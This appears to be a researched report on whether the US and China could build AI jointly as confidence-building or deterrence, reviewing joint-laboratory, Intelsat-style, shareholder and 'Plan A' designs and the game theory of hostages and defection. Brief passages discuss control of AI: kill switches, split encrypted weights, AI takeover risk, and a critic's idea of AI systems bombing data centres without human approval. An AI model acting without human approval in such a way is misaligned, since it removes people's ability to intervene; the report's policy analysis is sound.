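# Joint AI development between rival states as confidence-building or deterrence

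## What joint AI development between rivals means

Joint AI development means two or more states building AI systems, or the infrastructure for them, with shared ownership, staff or control. The debate mostly concerns rival states, meaning states that treat each other as possible military opponents, especially the United States and China. Supporters hope that a joint project would make each government less afraid of what the other is building and give each more to lose by cheating. Critics doubt both, and some think the project would lead one side to help arm the other.

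In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua. There is no public sign that they are developing AI together, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation.

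The usual argument for building AI together starts from the danger of a race. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the country that comes second could face an opponent with unassailable military dominance, so a government that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. A mutual ban would remove that danger, but they reject it because the same systems would also speed up science, cure diseases and create wealth. They therefore want both countries to get the technology at the same time. Their argument depends heavily on the premise that a lead in AI could decide a war. If the military value of AI arrives gradually, a lagging state has less to fear, and rivals have less reason to take the risks of working together.

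### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and computes a reply piece by piece. Numbers called model weights determine its behaviour. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

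Training finds the weights. Developers start with random numbers, give the model a stretch of text, have it predict the next fragment of a word, and measure how far off it was. A program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Narrower training follows, for example on problems with checkable answers. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together and running for weeks or months. Compute means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use.

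Inference means running the finished model. The chips must process the model's weights again for every question, so the number of copies a country can run at once depends on how much compute it can spare.

A model's weights are a file. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Goldstein and Salib call such a good non-rivalrous because one country's use of it does not hinder another's. A leading country could therefore let a lagging one catch up at once and at almost no cost. Know-how spreads nearly as easily, through the researchers who have it. A rival may not even need the file, since developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends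 on Cooperation* (2026), and China has replied that the Americans want a monopoly.

Chips, by contrast, can be withheld, because each one sits in one place and has a limited capacity, and a government that wants more has to buy them or build the factories. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. New American rules that stopped Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries have also reportedly slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Some chips still get through, and Nvidia's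 chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were at work.

A partner in a joint project can take back chips, or lose them, but it cannot take back weights or know-how once the other side has them. Weights are also of little use to a country that lacks the compute to run them at scale. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a state with one ten-thousandth of its rival's compute, which could run only one copy of the model for every 10,000 its rival runs.

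### Four forms of joint development

In a joint laboratory, scientists from both states work in one organisation on one model, and both governments can use it. Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American firm with a leading Chinese one. The two sides share people, methods and results, and usually chips. If each government holds the weights, each keeps a complete copy of the model when the project breaks up.

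Partners can share compute without sharing any research. They might jointly fund a data centre, put their chips side by side on neutral ground, or each place some chips on the other's territory, while still training separate models. Location matters a lot because the host state can use its police or soldiers to close the site. Two governments may agree to split inference compute roughly equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose, but if all the chips are in one country, the split lasts only as long as that country honours it.

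A joint research programme can also be limited to safety, meaning methods for keeping AI systems under control and checking what they can do. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. They give as examples a statement of shared aims that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul, which was coordination, and a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which was collaboration. Only collaboration is close to joint development. They think research on shared protocols and on verification (checking by technical or human means that a party keeps its commitments) may suit rivals best.

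Limiting such a programme to safety is hard. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety technique that also makes the model perform better. Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon involves government secrets, which a partner could leak. Bucknall and colleagues add that a state in the lead may refuse to take part because its rival could gain more from the work.

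The loosest form is mutual stakes in firms and supply chains, such as a joint venture, a block of shares, or a factory that depends on the other country's machines. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and benefited developers well beyond China. They also observe that American joint ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost, with semiconductors as the prime example, so American opponents of joint development can also cite this history.

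Firms enter such ventures for profit, and calling all of them joint development between states stretches the term. This report counts them only to the extent that governments arrange or protect them as a tie between the two countries. It excludes ordinary co-authorship because governments don't own or direct the work, even between American and Chinese researchers, who collaborate more than those of any other two countries.

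### Confidence-building and deterrence

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement that lowers fear of attack or cheating by making intentions or activities easier to see. There is a good deal of such fear between the United States and China. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, says that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

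A joint project might help by letting each side observe the other. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over each other's territory, so that rival militaries get used to a predictable routine of observation. Engineers in a shared data centre could similarly watch each other's work. People who have worked together for years also know whom to call when something odd happens. Shared results may calm a government that fears falling behind, because if both states hold the same leading model, neither has to worry that the other is about to pull ahead, so long as each believes that no better model exists.

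More openness can worry a rival instead of reassuring it, for example if its inspectors discover that the other side is a year ahead. Confidence-building also does not require joint development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that dialogue alone could serve as a confidence-building measure. Advocates of a joint laboratory therefore have to show that it would reassure the two governments more than talks and inspections could, and by enough to justify what each gives away.

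Deterrence means preventing an act by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. Military deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. In a joint project, the threat is that a defector would lose what it contributed or hoped to gain, such as chips, money or access to the next model. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the loss. If a state would forfeit $10 billion worth of chips for cheating but has only a one in ten chance of getting caught, its expected loss is $1 billion, so cheating would still be worthwhile if it valued a secret model at more than that.

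David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, holds that nobody could verify whether China honoured any commitment on AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. If he is right, the chance of catching a cheat is close to zero, and even a very large forfeit would not deter cheating. However, he was arguing against a mutual slowdown. Partners working in one building would see more of each other's work than two separate national industries do, although they still would not see work done at other sites.

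A joint project can deter without building confidence, or the reverse. Suppose two states build a data centre in a third country. In one version, each state pays $10 billion for its own half, locks the other out, and forfeits its half if it breaks the terms. Neither learns anything about the other's work, but both have a lot to lose. In another, they rent the chips by the month, and engineers from both countries sit in one control room and read the same logs. Each state sees everything that happens there, but either could leave and lose only a month's rent.

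### Defection

Defection means breaking the terms of a joint project. A state might do it in secret or quite openly, and it might do several of these things at once:

- run a covert parallel project, a secret national AI effort alongside the joint one, with the aim of overtaking it;
- hold back its best researchers and findings;
- withdraw with the results, above all with a copy of the weights;
- seize chips or buildings on its own territory, or cut off their electricity;
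- use the shared compute or the shared models for purposes that the agreement forbids;
- sabotage the work, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in infrastructure that the partners build together, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues raise.

Goldstein and Salib set out to prevent covert parallel projects. If two governments merely promised to share their frontier models, either could secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that each member knows it is at the frontier. This helps only while both governments can be sure that no better laboratory exists, so the original problem of verification remains. A defector could also copy the joint project's weights and methods and spend its own money improving them. It would still need its own compute, which is harder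 to hide than copied files because it requires a building full of chips.

A commitment problem underlies every item on the list. A state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once breaking it becomes profitable, and no court or police force can make two great powers keep their promises.

### Shared assets as hostages

Rulers once handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee a treaty. Game theorists use "hostage" more broadly, for any asset that a party would lose if it defected and that therefore makes its promise more credible. The main objection to joint development as a deterrent is that such hostages discourage defection in quiet times but stop doing so in a crisis.

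Hostage collapse happens when the assets a state keeps on a rival's soil no longer restrain it. Suppose that each state keeps a fifth of its chips on the other's soil, and that a dispute brings the two close to war. Each government now expects its chips to be seized however it behaves, so the prospect of losing them no longer gives it a reason to behave well. Much the same happens if a government comes to value something else more than the chips, such as a piece of territory or a model of its own that it expects to win the war.

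The sharing might then make matters worse. If relations break down, the state hosting the chips can seize them for its own use. This gives the owner a reason to pull out early, which the rival may mistake for preparation to attack. Sharing model weights does little to discourage defection, because a state that defects keeps its copy. It loses its share in the next model, but that matters little to a government that expects the project to end anyway.

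The objection applies to a crisis so advanced that the owner has written the asset off. A supporter can answer that the stake matters earlier, when it gives both governments a reason to settle the dispute. The disagreement is then largely about how soon in a crisis governments begin to write such assets off, and how much the assets restrain them until then.

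## Proposals for joint laboratories and shared compute

Goldstein and Salib make the most direct proposal for rivals to build AI together, in a joint laboratory, but they describe it only in outline. Other writers have worked out shares, votes and locks on the hardware, mostly for projects that the United States would lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a deal between the United States and China without a joint laboratory. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them.

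### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib contrast a mutual ban on AI with the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia limited nuclear launchers. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses or schools, but one that gave up frontier AI would also lose the technology's civilian benefits. Since they also distrust a bare promise to share models, they want both governments to back one laboratory and keep it ahead of all others.

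The laboratory might merge OpenAI with DeepSeek, for example, and would attract the best researchers from both countries with the highest pay and the most compute. Companies normally dislike their researchers discussing work with competitors, but Goldstein and Salib count such leaks as a benefit here because they want both countries to advance together. The two governments would direct their AI investments into the project, which could then gather the world's largest stock of compute.

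The joint laboratory's staff would train one general base model, then tune one version to American politics and values and another to Chinese ones. Goldstein and Salib call the roughly equal split of inference compute perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan.

The proposals do not specify where the laboratory would be, what a partner could take with it on leaving, or how either government would detect a secret project. They also leave open whether each government would hold the weights of its own version or only have access to it. A lot depends on those choices. If each country kept half of the chips at home, for example, either could withdraw, keep its half and, if it held the weights, immediately run the model alone.

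Keeping the laboratory ahead may be harder than setting it up. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that any currently feasible international project would be big enough to have a commanding lead. He thinks such a project would lead only if its members also banned frontier work by their own companies and agencies. Goldstein and Salib propose no such ban, so companies outside the merger would continue to compete with it. If one of them got ahead, the two governments would no longer know that they were at the frontier.

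Some interest in joint laboratories comes more from concern about the risks of AI than about the balance of power. According to the business news site PYMNTS, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have examined how to design an international laboratory in response to the dangers of highly advanced AI.

### An Intelsat for AGI

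Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a much more detailed design. Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and do it more cheaply. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded to build a worldwide satellite communications network. Intelsat's members owned shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it.

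Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a separate report on Intelsat by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. They regard Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and they find that the United States and its allies both did better than they would have alone. Intelsat is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals because, as Bostrom points out, the Soviet Union built a competing system, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries.

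Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. China could join later. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to admit China, and leaves Taiwan out to make China more willing to join.

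The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments and to companies, but the companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying the model or setting its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

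On these figures, China could join without gaining much control. Even if it bought the whole 23% and received its part of the reserved shares, it would have less than a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision, which takes more than a third. As a later member, it would also have no say in the founders' separate vote.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founding country a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founding countries agreed.

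Forethought wants these locks because the United States might otherwise seize the project once it has AGI, but it is not sure that the encryption is technically feasible. Even if it is, splitting up the weights protects a model only while it is in storage. A data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, if only inside the chips, and half of the chips would be in the United States. China would hold neither a part of the weights nor a kill switch, so it would depend on nine other governments to restrain one another.

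Under Forethought's proposal, member countries would ban the training of frontier AI models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other country would lose its trade in AI products, so the offer to China is also a threat. Forethought admits that its project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

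Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and others have proposed a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that governments would run jointly, named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that its members could be Western allies or most of the world. He thinks it would be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries. CERN has little reason to worry about theft, but someone who stole an unsafe AI model could run it before anyone had fixed it.

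### Rivals as shareholders

Bostrom prefers an "open global investment" model, which relies on ordinary company law. One or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, people all over the world buy their shares, and governments promise not to seize them. He argues that stock markets already provide much of this. In his example of a single American company, foreign governments could invest, including those the United States considers rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.

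He hopes a rival that owns part of the leading company will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He also expects rich and powerful people in many countries to defend a company they have put their own money into. Property law is old and well tested, so he thinks investors might trust it more than a new treaty body.

However, investors can share in the profits without gaining much control. Bostrom imagines a company with class A shares that carry one vote each, class B shares that carry 10 and class C shares that carry 1,000. Anyone might buy class A shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A Chinese state fund could then receive a fifth of the profits while holding almost none of the votes.

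The main danger to foreign investors is that the American government takes over the company once it becomes extremely valuable. Bostrom would spread data centres across several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort. He also suggests giving a group of countries cryptographic keys, with which they regularly send signed messages to the data centres in the United States. The machines keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the work.

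Bostrom thinks shares in the American project might make a rival's effort somewhat smaller or less urgent, but he does not expect them to end the race. Even if China had invested heavily in the project and trusted American promises about property, he thinks it might still run its own for fear that the United States would refuse to sell it the most capable AI. His caution seems right, because dividends are poor compensation for a military disadvantage. He can imagine rivals standing aside altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe, but their main reason would then be fear of the catastrophe rather than the shares.

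### Plan A and exposed data centres

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. A contributor to the scenario writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

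The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by licensing buyers and sending inspectors to the factories. They then look for existing chips by examining sales records and finding sites that use a lot of electricity, and the group estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Existing companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, still train the models, and both governments raise, at the same rate, a ceiling on what the models may do. Each country keeps its own regulators and AI industry, so the two countries share control of compute but do not conduct joint research.

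In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives four principles for the deal: buying time, making AI research transparent, spreading access to AI widely, and keeping the progress reversible. He wants reversibility because the world would keep building chips during the delay, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they paused it.

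Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, calculates how much compute growth would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 and roughly 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

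The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its own data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country detected that the other had broken the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres. Kokotajlo wants any breakdown to leave the two countries roughly where they were before the deal. Each would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach and in the same proportions as before the deal.

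Forethought doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a violator's data centres. If the United States started a secret intelligence explosion and China discovered it, China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would then destroy China's. China could instead join the race with its own data centres intact. Fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but in Plan A it would stop China from punishing the violation.

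Punishing a defector would mean destroying much more than its data centres. If the United States defected, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and it would lose its own in return. By then, these would make up most of both economies. The critique suggests that the two countries could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies with nobody able to intervene. The bombing might also come too late if detection took several days, because the intelligence explosion could be over by then or the defector could have copied the weights elsewhere.

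Plan A could also leave China stronger if it failed. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, with the rest in other countries, and China also has access to published American research. Destroying the data centres would bring the ratio of American to Chinese chips back to ten to one, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned. Forethought's critic is still sympathetic to Plan A, and judges that it reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

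Another objection is that the two governments would have to settle every dispute by threats. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company discovers a promising but risky training method, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree to ban it. Its author expects governments to want proper rules for such disputes before they make their economies vulnerable to each other. China might also destroy everyone's compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its economy depended less on AI than America's. One of the scenario's authors replies that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, and invites critics to propose a better procedure.

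Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats its host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Who holds what

| Design | Members | Chips | Weights | If a party breaks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China laboratory | Two rivals | Location open; roughly equal split of inference compute | Two tuned versions of one model; custody open | No terms given |
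| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies; China may join later | Half in the United States, the rest in other founding states | Encrypted, with a part for each founder | Founders can use kill switches and withhold consent to decrypt |
| Open global investment | Investors from any country, including rivals | Company data centres, some of them abroad | The company | Foreign governments can seize local data centres or withhold their signed messages |
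| Plan A | Two rivals, later joined by other states | American chips in Mongolia, Chinese chips in Canada | Companies, inside audited data centres | Each rival can destroy the other's data centres |

The joint laboratory and Plan A treat the two rivals as equal parties from the start, and they would also take the most from the United States. If inference chips were divided in the proportions that the AI Futures Project assumes at the beginning of its deal, with the United States holding 80% and China 8%, an equal split between them would require the United States to give China 45% of its chips. China could instead add nine times what it already had while the United States added none, but that would take years, and American companies would have to accept the delay.

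Forethought and Bostrom avoid this problem by leaving the United States in charge. This seems to make their projects easier to set up, but the projects also give China less reason to stop racing, since neither gives it control of a frontier model. Most of the projects' safeguards protect allies and investors from the United States. The projects might still restrain China somewhat if it joined and came to value its share, although it would mostly stand to lose money and access.

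### Power, speed and inspections

A joint laboratory could protect the United States and China from each other while leaving other states vulnerable to both. Goldstein and Salib want both countries to obtain systems that could guarantee military and economic dominance. Their proposal would preserve the balance between the two but give other states no part in it. Even a project that included more countries could become dangerously powerful. Forethought argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

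Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than a single country. Members insist on checks because each fears that the others will dominate it, and few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. This is a fairly good argument for preferring nine democracies to the United States alone, but it is much weaker for a laboratory with two owners, who might agree to check each other and exclude everyone else.

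Bostrom compares a project run by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, with world share ownership. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, of about 0.96 for the project and perhaps 0.90–0.92 for share ownership. But his estimate ignores the special shares in his own example. If a few founders held shares with 1,000 votes each, they would have far more of the control than of the profits.

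Plan A would give more companies in more countries access to frontier AI, and one of its authors defends it on that ground. Its critics worry about what the governments could see. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan limits full privacy to computing equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion chips to run without it. The plan's author replies that a much larger private share would also work. But a reader of the essay argues that the governments in charge would have every reason to drop such protections, whatever the original plan said.

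Another worry is that pooling money and talent brings dangerous systems sooner. Forethought acknowledges that a pooled project's much larger training runs would accelerate AI, but would accept earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to stop and start development. A project with no close competitor could pause for several months while its staff tested a model, and could hold back a model's ability to do AI research while developing safer abilities such as forecasting. Goldstein and Salib similarly expect a joint laboratory to invest more in safety because neither country would fear falling behind.

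A joint project can pause without losing its lead only if no competitor is close. Under Forethought's proposal, members would ban frontier training outside the project, so they might have time to pause. Goldstein and Salib's proposed laboratory would have to remain the best in the world while other companies continued to compete. If its staff paused for six months and a competitor didn't, the laboratory could lose the lead that was meant to reassure both governments. The governments would have to choose between a pause and that lead unless they also stopped the other companies.

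Stopping them would require inspections, in which case the two governments may not need a laboratory at all. They could spend the same diplomatic effort on inspecting each other's data centres, as Plan A proposes. A supporter of the laboratory can reply that a lagging state learns from inspections how far behind it is but gets the leading model from a joint laboratory, and that China would have more reason to admit inspectors if it got something in return. Under Plan A, however, companies already publish their research and China gets to build far more compute, so the United States is giving away much of what it would contribute to a laboratory.

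## The theory of hostages and defection

The joint laboratory, the Intelsat design and Plan A all assume that a government will keep its word if it stands to lose enough by breaking it. Game theorists have studied that assumption since the 1950s, mostly in work on nuclear weapons, business contracts and the causes of war. Their work gives reasonable support for the assumption when times are quiet, but it also suggests that restraint can disappear quickly once either government doubts that the project will last.

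### How a hostage supports a promise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling points out that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to pay. Rival states have no such court. Schelling suggests that they learn from gangsters and ancient despots, who also had to make agreements without trust. The ancients exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show that it was not poisoned, and even exchanged spies so that each side would get information it could believe.

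He imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union, with each year's children arriving before the previous group left. He saw no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war there, but he was not sure the Soviet government would believe this. He also thought Soviet leaders would find it nearly impossible to persuade Americans that a similar programme restrained the Soviet Union. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court has the same difficulty, because the enemy may suspect that he dislikes her.

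A hostage deters its owner from defecting to the extent that the owner values it, but it reassures the holder only to the extent that the holder believes the owner values it. China might put $10 billion worth of chips in a shared data centre and intend to protect them, while American officials suspect that it has already accepted their loss. The chips would then deter China without reassuring the United States.

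### Hostages that the holder wants for itself

The economist Oliver Williamson used hostages to explain business contracts. *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes between commitments, which partners make to protect a relationship, and threats, which rivals make to gain an advantage. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) models a supplier that must buy specialised equipment before it knows whether its customer will take the goods. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting a bond, which it forfeits if it cancels.

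An example shows why a customer might want to post a bond. Suppose the equipment costs 10, the goods cost another 30 to make, and the customer is equally likely to find it can resell them for any amount between 0 and 100. Without a bond, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, because the customer will cancel half the time. With a bond of 10 that the customer loses if it cancels, the supplier can charge 40. The customer then cancels only if the resale value is below 30, and its expected profit rises from 12.5 to 14.5.

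The supplier can offer the lower price partly because it can use the bond. If the bond were worthless to the supplier, the price would fall only to about 45.5 and the customer's expected profit would drop to 10.8, so the customer would do better to post nothing. But Williamson warns that a supplier that values the bond may provoke a cancellation, or find a technicality, to keep it. He therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and who needs a hostage only to prove that he is a good risk, to send the ugly one, because her captor would be less tempted to keep her.

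Advanced chips are an unusually tempting hostage because the host can use them. A host that wanted them could accuse its partner of running a secret parallel project and keep them as a penalty. Locks that only the owner could open would reduce the temptation, but the host would then get little compensation if the owner really did cheat. Rival states should probably accept that drawback, since no court would return the chips. Williamson's remedies include having both sides expose specialised assets and using arbitrators, but the United States and China would struggle to find one both would obey in a serious dispute.

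### When staying in the project pays

Whether a hostage restrains a state depends on four quantities. S is the value of the state's future share in the project, such as access to later models, and q is the chance that the project survives regardless of what the state does. p is the chance that its partner detects a defection and ends the state's share, and G is the gain from defecting.

A state that stays can expect qS. A state that defects gets G, and it also keeps its share if the project survives and nobody catches it, which adds (1 − p)qS. Staying pays when

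qS ≥ G + (1 − p)qS,

which simplifies to

pqS ≥ G.

The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose by defecting. Schelling made the same argument in words: many agreements hold only because the parties value their future dealings more than what they could gain by cheating now.

For example, a state might have a share worth 100, stand to gain 40 by defecting, and face an 80% chance of getting caught and losing its share. If it thinks the project has a 95% chance of surviving, its expected loss from defecting is 76, which is more than the gain, so it stays. If a crisis cuts the project's chance of surviving to 30%, the expected loss falls to 24 and the state leaves. The state is better off defecting when that chance is below 50%. If it could also seize its partner's hardware, and this raised its gain to 60, the threshold would rise to 75%.

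| Chance that the project survives | Expected loss from defecting | If the gain is 40 | If the gain is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76 | Stays | Stays |
| 60% | 48 | Stays | Leaves |
| 30% | 24 | Leaves | Leaves |

In the simplest form of hostage collapse, a state's expectations change and the hostage stops deterring it from defecting, though the agreement, the chips and the inspectors can all stay the same. The political scientist Dale Copeland makes a related argument that trade restrains a state only while the state expects it to continue.

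The example also suggests that governments can start to write off their assets in a crisis before they regard the project as doomed. With a gain of 60, the state would leave while it still thought the project had a 70% chance of surviving. A larger share or a smaller gain would keep the state in for longer. However, if the gain exceeded 80, the state would leave even if it were certain that the project would otherwise survive.

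Better detection can help deter defection, but punishing on weaker evidence can have the opposite effect. Schelling notes that, for a given budget, a warning system that is less likely to mistake a bomber for a seagull is generally more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. If partners begin to punish on weaker evidence, they might catch 90% of defectors instead of 80%, but give a loyal member a 20% chance of losing its share by mistake. Cheating would then raise a state's risk of punishment by 70 percentage points instead of 80. At a 95% chance of survival, its expected loss from defecting would fall from 76 to 66.5.

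### When each side fears the other will leave

So far the project's chance of survival has come from outside, but much of it depends on the partner. Suppose that two states both face the numbers in the first example, and that the project ends for both if either gets caught defecting. Outside events leave a 95% chance of survival. If r is the chance that the partner defects, then

q = 0.95 × (1 − 0.8r).

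The project has a 95% chance of surviving if the partner is certain to stay, but only a 19% chance if the partner is certain to defect. A state can then expect these payoffs:

| | Partner stays | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays** | 95 | 19 |
| **State defects** | 59 | 43.8 |

A state that defects against a loyal partner gains 40 and has a one in five chance of keeping a share worth 95, for an expected total of 59. Staying would give it 95. But if the partner is going to defect, staying yields 19 and defecting yields 43.8. The outcome is therefore stable if both states stay or if both defect, even though each gets less than half as much when both defect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare.

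Fear alone can move the two states from cooperation to defection, even if neither government wants the project to end. In the example, a state defects once it thinks its partner is more than about 59% likely to do so. If American officials believed a rumour that China was about to withdraw, they might start moving their best researchers home. Chinese officials would see the researchers leaving and conclude that they should withdraw too.

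It takes much less fear to do this in a crisis. If outside events reduced the project's chance of survival to 60%, a 21% chance that the partner would defect would be enough. If the gain from defecting rose to 60 while outside conditions stayed calm, a 26% chance would be enough.

Schelling studied a similar fear in a householder and a burglar, both armed, who might each shoot only because he expects the other to. In his formal version, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being the victim of a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. He found that a 20% chance on each side did not add to the risk of attack, because both could see that neither had reason to strike first. Once either side's chance passed 50%, both attacked. Doubts between calm and well-informed governments might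 therefore have no visible effect on a joint project until they suddenly ended it. Schelling thought that suspicion would build more gradually if people became nervous, or if they relied on an imperfect warning system and kept adjusting it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is sceptical that a stag hunt would stop two states from cooperating, because they could talk to each other and agree to cooperate. The payoffs above give some reason to doubt this. A state that plans to defect still wants its partner to stay, since it then gets 59 instead of 43.8. It would give the same assurances as a loyal state, so the assurances would reveal very little. Fearon makes much the same point about threats, arguing that if a state benefits from an announcement whatever its intentions, its rival learns nothing from it.

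The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposes that states build trust through costly reassurance. A state that wants to cooperate makes a gesture that a state planning to exploit its partner would be unwilling to copy. For example, a state joining a joint laboratory might close its own frontier project before its partner does. A state hoping to overtake its partner in secret would lose its means of doing so by closing its project. The partner has to be able to see the closure and believe that no other project exists. The gesture also has to be large enough to rule out a bluff, but not so large that it ruins the state making it if the partner defects anyway.

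### Copied knowledge and future access

A hostage works only if the other side can take it away. Copied model weights do not meet this condition, because a defector keeps them, and having them can even make it easier to leave. *Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (Ahmadjian and Oxley, 2006), a study of Japanese carmakers and their suppliers, argues that the strength of a hostage arrangement depends on the hostage's value, durability and observability.

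Suppose 20 of the 100 points in the first example come from a model that the state has now copied. The state would keep those 20 points if it defected, so the amount at risk falls to 80. If the copy also makes it easier to continue alone, raising the gain from defecting from 40 to 60, the state will stay only if it thinks the project has at least about a 94% chance of surviving, up from 50% before it had the copy.

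Future access is a stronger hostage because the partner can withhold it. It includes the next model, the findings that make it possible, and time on chips that the defector does not control. It also renews itself, unlike chips, which lose value as better ones appear. But like other hostages, it loses value in a crisis. It also loses value as the state learns to build comparable models alone.

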